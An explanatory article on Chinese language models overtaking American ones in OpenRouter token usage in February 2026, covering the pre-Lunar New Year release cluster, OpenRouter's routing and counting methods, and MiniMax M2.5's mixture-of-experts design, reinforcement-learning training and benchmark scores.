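# The Lunar New Year 2026 Chinese model releases and the rise in their use on OpenRouter

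## What is OpenRouter, and what did it record in February 2026?

OpenRouter is an American company that sells access to language models made by other companies. Developers can use several hundred models, from firms such as Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, through one connection and on one bill. The company ranks the models its customers use most by tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. By a Chinese newspaper's count, Chinese models on that ranking processed more tokens than American ones for the first time in the week of 9 to 15 February 2026, just before Lunar New Year's Day on 17 February. A week later, four of the five most used models were Chinese: M2.5 from MiniMax, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, GLM-5 from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek V3.2 from DeepSeek.

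OpenRouter, the company behind the ranking, was founded in 2023, is based in New York and has 100 employees, according to a profile by Marks (2026) for the research firm Contrary Research. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that at the end of 2025 OpenRouter had millions of customers and offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers.

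### Tokens, hosts and agents

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is split into several. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens is very roughly 750 billion words. Prompt tokens are the text that goes into the model, and completion tokens are the text that comes out. Many recent models also write intermediate reasoning before they answer, which Aubakirova and colleagues count as completion tokens. Developers pay a set price per million tokens, usually higher for completion tokens than for prompt tokens.

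An application programming interface (API) is a fixed way for one program to request something from another over a network. It specifies an address, a message format and, for paid services, a key that identifies the payer. For instance, a customer-service tool can send a customer's question to a model's API and receive a text answer, and the customer may never learn which model generated it.

The company that runs a model on its servers is the host. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the host is either the developer or a cloud company with the developer's permission. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so any company with enough hardware can download them, run the model and charge for access. M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are all open-weight, so a request for one of them may run in an American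 data centre, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing from it.

A "Chinese model" is one whose developer is based in China, regardless of where the model runs or who uses it. Most of OpenRouter's users are outside China. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What's the Reason?* reports that 47.17% of OpenRouter's users in 2025 were American and 6.01% were Chinese. Such figures are approximate. Aubakirova and colleagues based their own regional breakdown on each account's billing location, which can mislead when a company pays centrally for staff in several countries.

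An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly, with tools, until it has finished a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits the files of a software project, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connects to a user's messaging apps and can browse the web, manage files or send email. Agents use many tokens because a model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent normally has to resend the history of the task each time. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. Over ten calls, the prompts grow from 10,000 to 28,000 tokens and total 190,000, although the full record of the task is only 30,000 tokens long at the end. One person using an agent for an afternoon can therefore use more tokens than many people asking single questions.

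### How OpenRouter passes on a request

A developer normally names a model in each request to OpenRouter. OpenRouter then automatically chooses a host to run that model, unless the developer has set a preference.

An open-weight model often has several hosts with different prices, and OpenRouter had a default rule for choosing among them. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* already included this rule in February 2025, and OpenRouter was still describing it in mid-2026, so it very probably applied in February 2026. OpenRouter first puts any host with a significant outage in the past 30 seconds last in its order of preference. It then picks one of the cheapest remaining hosts at random, weighting each by one divided by the square of its price. The other hosts serve as fallbacks if the first choice fails.

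If host *i* charges *pᵢ* per million tokens, its chance of receiving the request first is 1/*pᵢ*² divided by the sum of 1/*p*² over all the hosts in the draw. If three hosts charge $1, $2 and $3, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so the cheapest gets about 73% of first attempts, the middle one 18% and the most expensive 8%. OpenRouter's example uses the same prices but supposes that the $2 host has just had outages. The draw is then between the other two, and the $1 host is nine times as likely as the $3 host to go first.

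OpenRouter has since changed this. By mid-2026 it sorted hosts by the quality of their tool calls whenever a request included tools, as an agent's requests do. The November 2026 version of *Provider Routing* describes a default that weighs measured price, speed and reliability together for every request.

OpenRouter favours low prices when choosing between hosts of the same model, but it does not normally replace the requested model with a cheaper one. A developer who asks for Claude gets Claude, unless they have listed backup models in case the first one fails or use the Auto Router, a feature that picks a model for each prompt. Outside those cases, a shift of traffic from American to Chinese models means that developers, or the makers of the apps they use, changed which model they requested.

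### How OpenRouter counts

According to OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, each answer comes with a record of the number of input and output tokens, any reasoning tokens, the cost, and how many input tokens the host read from a cache, a store of text it had already processed. OpenRouter also logs the time, the model and the host. Aubakirova and colleagues used only such records and had no access to the text of prompts or answers.

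To rank models, OpenRouter adds up each model's prompt and completion tokens from these records for each day in Coordinated Universal Time. The September 2026 version of its *AI Model Rankings*, which dates from seven months after the crossover, gives the fullest account of the method. OpenRouter ranks variants separately, so a free version of a model has its own entry, and it leaves out requests that a user or app keeps private. The weekly figure covers the seven most recent complete days.

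The token counts come from each provider's own tokenizer, and tokenizers split text differently, which affects any comparison between countries. The same page of English may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,150 for another. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* therefore warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable.

The other is coverage, since a company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic does not appear in the ranking, however much it uses. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a representative lens on how people use language models. OpenRouter is more careful on its rankings page, where it says the figures describe traffic through OpenRouter and do not represent the whole market, the number of users or the money they spend. That is the safer way to read the February figures.

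### The figures for February

OpenRouter's February ranking listed models but gave no totals by country. *National Business Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, calculated those totals by grouping the models on the weekly list by country and adding up each group. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026), a June article in the newspaper's weekly series, describes the figures as the newspaper's own calculation from OpenRouter's data and limits the national totals to models on the list. The totals therefore leave out every model below the top nine or ten.

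The newspaper's total for Chinese models was 2.27 trillion tokens for 2 to 8 February, still below the American total. Chinese models overtook American ones in the week of 9 to 15 February, with 4.12 trillion tokens against 2.94 trillion. For 16 to 22 February, the Chinese total rose to 5.16 trillion and the American total fell to 2.70 trillion. These last two figures were the most widely repeated. *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage*, published by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international service, repeated them and credited the newspaper, but its headline claims much more than data from one platform can support.

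Reports of a 127% rise refer to the Chinese total, which grew from 2.27 to 5.16 trillion tokens over these three weeks. Some 1.85 trillion of the increase, or 64%, came between the first week and the second, when the Chinese total grew by 81%. Between the second week and the third, it grew by 25%, while the American total fell by 0.24 trillion, or about 8%. This widened the Chinese lead from 1.18 to 2.46 trillion. Chinese growth accounted for more than four fifths of the widening, and American decline for the rest.

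For individual models there is a more direct record. On 22 February 2026 OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* displayed these ten at the top:

| Place | Model | Developer | Country | Tokens in the week (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M2.5 | MiniMax | China | 2.83 |
| 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | China | 1.10 |
| 3 | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | China | 0.950 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | United States | 0.838 |
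| 5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | 0.742 |
| 6 | Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | United States | 0.644 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | United States | 0.628 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | United States | 0.549 |
| 9 | Trinity Large Preview (free) | Arcee AI | United States | 0.444 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | United States | 0.437 |

M2.5 processed half of the Chinese tokens in the table, more than the next two models together. The March article *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026) counts 9 to 15 March as the model's fifth week in a row in first place, so M2.5 already led the list in the week of the crossover.

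The four Chinese models in the table total 5.62 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the newspaper's 5.16 trillion, probably partly because the two totals cover different weeks. If OpenRouter applied its later rule in February, a page displayed on the 22nd covered the seven complete days from the 15th to the 21st, while the newspaper's week ran from the 16th to the 22nd. A one-day difference can matter when use is changing fast. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026), published on 25 February, lists M2.5 at 2.45 trillion tokens for a week, and by the 28th CGTN was reporting about 1.7 trillion for the same model. These figures could all be correct, since they cover different seven-day periods.

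The American totals match less closely. The six American models in the table add up to 3.54 trillion, compared with the newspaper's 2.70 trillion, and a one-day difference in the period covered is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Places six to ten are all American, so the American total depends heavily on how many models the list includes. The Chinese models lead by 91% in the newspaper's totals and by 59% in the table.

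All these volumes are small by the standards of late 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* reports 210 trillion tokens on the platform in the week to 22 November, about forty times the Chinese total that made news in February.

Chinese models were already in use on OpenRouter before 2026. Aubakirova and colleagues, whose data end in November 2025, found that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024. Over the following year, their share averaged about 13% and reached nearly 30% in some weeks, with most of the growth in the second half of 2025. The study also found that use of open-weight models jumped when major models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were released, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks.

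That history is consistent with two explanations of what happened in February. The timing of the releases may have caused the crossover, or it may only have determined the week in which it happened. M2.5 and GLM-5 both came out that week, amid a run of Chinese releases before the holiday, and on past form new models of that quality would bring a jump in use. But the Chinese share had been rising for a year, and in the same weeks developers were also responding to low prices, offers of free access and a new wave of agents that use enormous numbers of tokens. Any of these might have pushed the Chinese total above the American one without a cluster of launches.

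## Why did so many Chinese models appear before Lunar New Year?

Chinese AI companies treat the start of the New Year break as a launch deadline, and in 2026 several also wanted to release their models before a new one they expected from DeepSeek. This explains part of the cluster, but of the four Chinese models in OpenRouter's top five, only GLM-5 and M2.5 came out in the last days before the holiday. By New Year's Day, Kimi K2.5 was three weeks old and DeepSeek V3.2 was eleven weeks old, and together they accounted for about a third of the Chinese models' tokens in the 22 February ranking. Zhipu and MiniMax were also releasing a new main model roughly every two months, so both would probably have released one by early March anyway.

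### The releases from December to the holiday

| Date | Model | Developer | Days before New Year's Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 78 |
| 22 December | GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI | 57 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 21 |
| 29 January | Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 19 |
| 6 February | GLM-5, unnamed, as "Pony Alpha" | Zhipu AI | 11 |
| Shortly before GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | at least 6 |
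| Shortly before GLM-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI (US) | at least 6 |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 6 |
| 12 February | M2.5 | MiniMax | 5 |
| 14 February | Seed 2.0 | ByteDance | 3 |
| 16 February | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 1 |

Most of these dates come from the developers. DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.2 on 1 December, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives the date as 27 January, ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) is dated 14 February, and Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.5 on 16 February. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) puts Kimi K2.5 and Seed 2.0 one day earlier, which makes no difference here. OpenRouter's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists that model's date as 29 January, but a social media post reproduced by TestingCatalog (2026) described it as new on 2 February.

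GLM-5 is harder to date, but Zhipu most likely released it on 11 February and formally announced it on the 12th. Zhipu's release log, *New Released*, and the financial news service Caixin Global (2026) both give 12 February. But a Reuters dispatch from Beijing dated 11 February already describes the release and cites a company press release. The research firm SemiAnalysis also dates the model's repository on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, to the 11th. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5*, a blog post of the same date, describes running the model through OpenRouter. Time zones could explain the last two dates, because early on 12 February in Beijing it was still the 11th in Europe and America, but they can't explain the date of the Reuters dispatch.

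Some developers had been using GLM-5 since the previous Friday without knowing it. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that on 6 February OpenRouter added a free model called Pony Alpha without naming its developer, and that it processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day. GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Zhipu acknowledged the model was its own on 12 February. Before then, anyone grouping models by country would have had to guess where Pony Alpha belonged.

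MiniMax put M2.5 on its overseas agent website on the evening of 11 February, according to Reuters. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* dates the announcement and the Hugging Face repository to the 12th and the licence to the 13th. The parameters may have been added slightly later, since mlabonne (2026) could not find them in the repository when reviewing the model around its launch. The relevant date for counting tokens on OpenRouter is 12 February, given in OpenRouter's *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). M2.5 therefore took first place for the week of 9 to 15 February with only about four days of use.

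American companies also released models in these weeks. Hugging Face points out that Zhipu compared GLM-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, from November, although Anthropic had since released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Opus 4.6 was seventh in OpenRouter's ranking of 22 February, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not in the top ten. So a pause in American releases does not explain the crossover, though Chinese companies released more models.

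The releases were also more varied than the OpenRouter ranking suggests. The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock*, a Reuters list from 14 February, covers nine companies and includes a video generator from ByteDance, a compressed model for phones from Tencent and a model for robots from the startup Dexmal. Little of this could have added to OpenRouter's token counts for language models.

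### DeepSeek's example and its expected next model

Reporters most often explained the rush by pointing to R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, shortly before that year's holiday. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value in a single day that month, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch*, and DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store. R1's success also surprised DeepSeek's larger Chinese rivals. Baptista (2026), in *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*, judged that ByteDance had probably timed its February release to avoid being caught off guard again.

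A repeat seemed likely. In January 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek would launch its next model, V4, in mid-February, with strong programming abilities, according to Dunya News' *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*. Osawa and Liu reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba to Launch New Models in Race for AI Supremacy* that both companies were planning launches around the holiday. By 12 February, startups and large companies were hurrying to release products before DeepSeek did, according to *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China’s AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star.

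DeepSeek did not release V4 in time for Lunar New Year. ChinaTalk had seen nothing official by 18 February, although DeepSeek's chatbot had begun to accept up to a million tokens at once, which some users took for a test of V4. On 3 April The Information still expected the launch "in the next few weeks". DeepSeek's rivals could still have hurried their releases because they expected V4, since they could not have known it would be late. But DeepSeek's own place in the February ranking came from a model it had released on 1 December.

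The evidence for this motive is mostly inference by reporters and investors. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters's request for comment, and MiniMax did not mention the holiday or DeepSeek in its announcement of M2.5. There is better evidence that Zhipu and MiniMax were aiming for the holiday, whatever their reason. Hugging Face reports that Zhipu had announced in advance a release window around the Spring Festival, the Chinese name for the holiday. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Zhipu and MiniMax both planned to release before the break. At that point, MiniMax planned to release M2.2.

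The memory of R1 can't fully explain the timing, because Chinese companies also released a run of models in the weeks before the 2025 holiday (Fortune, 2025), and presumably planned most of them before anyone knew what R1 would do to share prices. Analysts quoted by Fortune suspected that the companies had coordinated. ChinaTalk's explanation for 2026 is more mundane, seems more plausible, and applies every year: teams want to finish before everyone leaves for the break, and a launch just before it reaches people who are at home looking at social media.

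### Stock listings and holiday giveaways

Zhipu and MiniMax, which both released models in the week of the crossover, had just listed their shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu listed on 8 January and raised $558 million. MiniMax listed the same month and raised $620 million, according to The Standard. A newly listed company has an interest in showing investors a new product, and investors did respond. Zhipu's shares closed 29% higher on 12 February and had more than tripled since the listing, according to *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026). The next day, a regulatory filing showed that Zhipu was planning a second listing, in Shanghai.

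None of this shows that the listings set the release dates. The share price reflects how investors received GLM-5, but other news also may have affected it, since The Star notes that the bank JPMorgan had begun covering the company that week. MiniMax's schedule also makes the link unlikely. One of its engineers said that training M2.5 took about two months, as mlabonne reports, so the work probably began in December, before the shares were on sale. The listing might still have affected the final weeks of preparation. January listings also can't explain why Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released models in the same period, since none of them listed that month.

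The holiday giveaways were much larger and had even less to do with OpenRouter. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba committed 3 billion yuan (about $400 million) to promoting its Qwen app, Tencent committed 1 billion to its Yuanbao app, and Baidu committed 500 million to its own chatbot. Alibaba spent its money on coupons for food and drink that people ordered by asking the chatbot. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a 19-year-old delivery driver in Beijing who normally used ByteDance's Doubao but tried Qwen because it was giving away milk tea. The Qwen app's daily users rose from 7 million to 58 million, according to figures from the data company QuestMobile that Baptista cites. ByteDance sponsored state television's New Year gala and gave robots and smartwatches to Doubao users. China's market regulator eventually warned companies against this kind of competition.

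The Edge Singapore's *Alibaba unveils major AI model upgrade ahead of DeepSeek release* reports that the week of Lunar New Year has historically been critical for getting people in China to adopt new apps. That gave Alibaba and ByteDance a good reason to have a new model ready by mid-February. But someone ordering tea in the Qwen app is using Alibaba's own service, so those tokens don't pass through OpenRouter. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu ran the big holiday campaigns, and none of their models was in OpenRouter's top ten on 22 February.

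### Ordinary release cycles

Zhipu's log allows an estimate of how far the holiday moved GLM-5. Among its main language models, Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025, GLM-4.6 on 30 September, GLM-4.7 on 22 December, GLM-5 on 12 February 2026, GLM-5.1 on 7 April, GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 18 August. The gaps are 64, 83, 52, 54, 70 and 63 days. The 52-day gap before GLM-5 is the shortest, but the next is only two days longer and had no holiday deadline. The other five gaps average 67 days. At that pace GLM-5 would have appeared around 27 February, about two weeks later than it did.

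This is a rough estimate. GLM-5 was a bigger step than the releases before and after it, with about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.7, so it might normally have taken longer than average. In that case, the holiday could have brought its release forward by more than two weeks.

MiniMax released models at least as fast. According to its announcement, it released M2, M2.1 and M2.5 in the three and a half months from late October, or one every seven or eight weeks. M2.7 followed M2.5 by 34 days, on 18 March. Nothing in that record suggests that M2.5 was an unusual effort for the New Year.

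Moonshot's release pattern looks similar, though slower. *Kimi K2.5* (Willison, 2026) traces the series from K2 in July through K2 Thinking in November to K2.5 in late January. Moonshot may have timed K2.5 for the holiday three weeks later, but the date also fits the company's usual interval between releases. Of all these releases, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 seems the most likely to have been timed for the holiday. It came out on Lunar New Year's Eve, and Alibaba had last upgraded its main series, to Qwen3, the previous April.

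The Lunar New Year deadline probably drew releases into one week that would otherwise have been spread across several. Some overlap is expected by chance when companies release models this often. If MiniMax releases a model every eight weeks, it has about a one in eight chance of releasing in the same week as any given Zhipu model, even if neither company pays attention to the other or to the calendar. But chance is a less likely explanation for the whole cluster, because ByteDance and Alibaba followed within five days and earlier reports said all four companies were aiming for the holiday.

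### Could the holiday have raised demand on OpenRouter?

About 6% of OpenRouter's users were Chinese in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, so very few users were likely to be celebrating Lunar New Year. If Chinese users also accounted for 6% of the tokens, their share would have been about 0.42 trillion of the 7.06 trillion processed by the models in *National Business Daily*'s count in the week of the crossover. Even if all of that use was new that week and went to Chinese models, it would explain less than a quarter of the 1.85 trillion token rise in the Chinese models' total. To explain the whole rise, users in China would have needed to send about 26% of the tokens, all of them new.

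The share of tokens could differ from the share of users, since one person running agents can use more tokens than hundreds of casual users. A holiday seems unlikely to increase agent use, because programmers on holiday presumably send fewer requests from work. The official break began on 15 February, the last day of the crossover week. The Chinese total still grew by 25% the following week, which fell entirely within the break.

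Publicity is a more plausible route. Baptista writes that Chinese companies hoped their New Year launches would attract attention abroad as well as at home, and a run of launches in one week let foreign reporters cover them as a single story. Some developers in America or Europe may have tried M2.5 or GLM-5 because of that coverage. But the release that drew the most comparisons with R1 was ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which went viral in China and won praise from Elon Musk. Seedance generates video, so it would have been no use to a developer looking for a model to write code.

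## How does MiniMax M2.5 work, and how good was it?

M2.5 uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token, so it is fast and cheap to run for a model of its size. MiniMax trained it mainly to work as an agent, especially on programming tasks. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the best-known programming test, even when someone other than MiniMax ran it. On newer tasks it scored about eleven points lower than Opus, and the other three Chinese models in OpenRouter's top five also beat it. M2.5 was good enough for developers to take it seriously, but quality alone can't explain its large lead on OpenRouter.

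### Mixture of experts

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's numbers separately, and usually holds most of the model's parameters. A conventional (dense) model uses all of these parameters for every token.

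M2.5 is a mixture of experts. It has the same architecture as MiniMax's M2, as mlabonne notes, and MiniMax describes that architecture in a technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The model has 62 layers, and the list of numbers for each token is 3,072 long. MiniMax split the feed-forward part of each layer into 256 small networks called experts, and each token uses eight of them:

1. A small component called the router compares the token's numbers with a learned pattern for each expert and gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
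2. The router adds a learned correction to each score, which helps to stop a few popular experts from taking most of the work.
3. The eight experts with the highest corrected scores process the token. The other 248 do nothing.
4. The layer combines the eight results and passes them on to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 256 experts.

Despite the name, nobody assigns a subject such as law or Python to an expert. The division of labour develops during training.

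M2.5 has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token. Well over 220 billion are in the experts. Each token uses one in every 32 experts, or about 7 billion parameters, plus nearly 3 billion in the parts that every token passes through, mainly attention.

The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation the model does, because each one is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. M2.5 therefore needs about 20 billion operations per token, whereas a dense model with 229.9 billion parameters would need about 460 billion, or 23 times as many.

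A host still has to keep all 229.9 billion parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. That takes about 230 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A company can spread the cost of that memory over many customers' requests, but someone running the model at home for one person can't.

MiniMax chose many small experts after testing the idea on a model with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. It replaced 32 experts, two of which processed each token, with 128 smaller ones, eight of which processed each token. The number of total and active parameters stayed the same, but the model's score rose from 19.6 to 24.1 on a mathematics test and from 29.7 to 32.5 on a programming test.

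The active parameter count also leaves out some of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. MiniMax tried a design that reduced this computation by limiting some layers to a window of recent text. On one test of finding information in 128,000 tokens, this design scored 72 and full attention scored 90, though both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens. MiniMax kept full attention, which takes more computation on long inputs but suits agents, whose prompts are often long.

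### Training on real tasks

MiniMax pretrained the M2 models on 29.2 trillion tokens of text, then trained them on worked examples in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The agent is supposed to keep the earlier reasoning in the history it resends to the model. MiniMax found that keeping it improved results, especially on long searches and programming tasks, but it also makes each prompt longer.

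MiniMax then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. MiniMax reports that M2.5 trained on programming tasks in more than 200,000 environments, covering over ten programming languages. An environment is a working copy of a software project or other workspace, with a task and a way to score the result.

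MiniMax built many of these from public changes to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For a bug fix, an automated process sets up the code from before the fix in an isolated container so that it runs. It then finds the tests that failed before the human programmer's fix and passed afterwards, and the tests that passed both times. The model gets a description of the bug and has to repair the code. The first group of tests checks the repair, and the second checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

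Tests like these don't exist for a new app built from a written request, so MiniMax used another agent as the judge. The agent starts the app, clicks the buttons, fills in the forms and rates the appearance, and it immediately rejects any app that doesn't run. MiniMax also turned most of its staff's tasks into training environments.

### Forge

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model instructions, runs its tools and manages its history. Claude Code and its open-source alternative OpenCode are both scaffolds. A model trained with only one scaffold may do badly in another, where the tools have different names or the history has a different format.

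MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes the system the company built to deal with this. Forge separates the agent from the software that trains the model. The agent sends its requests to a gateway, much as it would to any model's API. Behind the gateway, one engine runs the current version of M2.5 and returns its answers. A data store collects the record of each attempt, and a second engine uses those records to adjust the model's parameters, then sends the new version to the first engine.

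MiniMax can train M2.5 with an agent without changing the agent or knowing how it works inside. The company trained the model with hundreds of kinds of scaffold, which used thousands of formats for calling tools. Some scaffolds shorten or delete their own history during a task, so M2.5 also practiced continuing with only part of the record. This training is particularly useful on OpenRouter, where customers bring agents that MiniMax has never seen.

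Forge also had to handle attempts that took anywhere from seconds to hours. If the model trains on whichever attempts finish first, it gets mostly short, easy tasks at the start and hard ones later, which makes learning unstable. If it trains on them strictly in order, one slow task holds up everything behind it. MiniMax compromised by using any finished attempt within a limited window at the front of the queue. With 1,000 attempts and a window of 300, attempt 250 can be used before attempt 1, but attempt 900 has to wait even if it has finished.

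An agent's requests repeat earlier history, so Forge also saves computation by merging the calls into a tree and processing each shared stretch of text once. For the ten-call task in the first section, it would process roughly 30,000 tokens instead of 190,000. Several attempts at the same task also share a beginning, which increases the saving. MiniMax reports that training ran up to 40 times faster, with mathematically identical results.

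### CISPO and the rewards

CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) is the rule that turns scores into changes in the parameters. "IS" stands for importance sampling, a correction for learning from text that a slightly older version of the model wrote. MiniMax needs the correction because it uses each batch of attempts for several updates, and after the first update the model has changed since it made the attempts.

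MiniMax introduced the method in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on an earlier model. Training adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over many tasks:

*J* = (1/*N*) Σ sg(*r̂ₜ*) × *Âₜ* × log *π*(*oₜ*)

The sum covers all *N* tokens in a group of attempts at the same task. *π*(*oₜ*) is the probability that the current model gives to token *oₜ*, given the text before it. The advantage, *Âₜ*, is positive if the attempt went better than a baseline and negative if it went worse, so increasing *J* makes tokens from good attempts more likely and tokens from bad attempts less likely.

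CISPO gets the weight *r̂ₜ* by clipping *rₜ*, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older model that generated it. For the M2 models, *r̂ₜ* equals *rₜ* up to a ceiling of 1 + *ε* and stays at the ceiling when *rₜ* is higher. The "sg" stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the weight as a fixed number when calculating how to change the parameters.

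Clipping in PPO and GRPO, two widely used earlier methods, drops a token from the update if it comes from a good attempt and has already become much more likely. MiniMax found that this removed words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. Suppose "Wait" had a probability of 1% when the model wrote it, and an update has raised that to 3%, a ratio of 3. With a limit of 1.2, PPO would ignore the token in the next update, but CISPO would still count it, with a weight of 1.2.

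MiniMax tested CISPO by training Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, on mathematics problems. CISPO matched DAPO, a competing method that raises the limit, in half as many training steps. This is good evidence that CISPO works for mathematical reasoning. MiniMax did not publish a similar comparison for M2.5, so it's unclear how much CISPO contributed to M2.5's skill as an agent.

For agents, MiniMax also changed the reward. A score at the end says little about which of several hundred actions helped, so the reward at each step has three parts:

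reward = *α* × process + *β* × speed + performance

The process part penalises faults during the attempt, such as a badly formed tool call or a mixture of languages. The speed part shrinks as the attempt takes longer relative to a reference time, which encourages the model to run several tools at once when none depends on another's result. The performance part covers success at the task, and *α* and *β* set the weights of the other two parts.

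MiniMax calculates a token's advantage by adding up only the rewards from the token's step onwards and subtracting the baseline. A bad tool call at step 40 therefore doesn't count against a good decision at step 41.

### MiniMax's own results

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark MiniMax put first in its announcement, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Multi-SWE-Bench is a similar benchmark in other programming languages. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

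| Test | M2.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | MiniMax's set-up for M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.2 | less than a point away | Claude Code, default instructions replaced, average of four runs |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.7 | 78.9 | Droid, default instructions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1 | 75.9 | OpenCode, default instructions |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | 51.3 | 50.3 | Claude Code, default instructions replaced, average of four runs |
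| BrowseComp | 76.3 | 84.0 | Search agent that deletes its history at 30% of the maximum length |

M2.5 led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified by 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.2 in another, or four problems and one problem out of 500. These leads are too small to be meaningful, so it's fair to call the models equal on this test. The scaffold made a bigger difference, as M2.5 scored about four points lower with OpenCode than with Claude Code.

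MiniMax's 76.3% on BrowseComp is a score for M2.5 with "context management", which is the deletion of history described in the last row. Deleting history lets a search continue for much longer than the model's memory would otherwise allow.

MiniMax also reported that the average time per SWE-bench problem fell from 31.3 minutes with M2.1 to 22.8 minutes with M2.5, almost the same as the 22.9 minutes for Opus 4.6. It called this 37% faster, which is the increase in problems solved per hour, while the time per problem fell by 27%. The speed reward, the model's ability to use tools in parallel and its slightly lower token use may all have helped, but MiniMax did not separate their effects.

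M2.5 was further behind on other tests. In the comparison MiniMax published in May, it scored 51.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, against 65.4 for Opus 4.6. It scored 26.6 against Opus's 43.7 on writing a whole software project from a description, and 33.8 against 69.0 on financial modelling. MiniMax had said in February that M2.5 won 59% of comparisons with other mainstream models on office work, but that was on MiniMax's own test, judged by a language model.

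M2.5 also trailed on general reasoning and knowledge. MiniMax reported on the model's Hugging Face page that M2.5 scored 19.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 30.7 for Opus 4.6. The older M2.1 had scored slightly higher than M2.5, at 22.2.

### Independent tests

The maintainers of SWE-bench ran their own comparison in February. Willison (2026) reproduced the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* and pointed out that every model had the same simple agent and the same instructions. SWE-rebench, a separate project, regularly collects new problems from GitHub, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Its February set has 57 problems from 46 projects.

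| Model | SWE-bench Verified, maintainers' run (%) | SWE-rebench, February problems (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 58.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8 | 60.9 | 9.9 |

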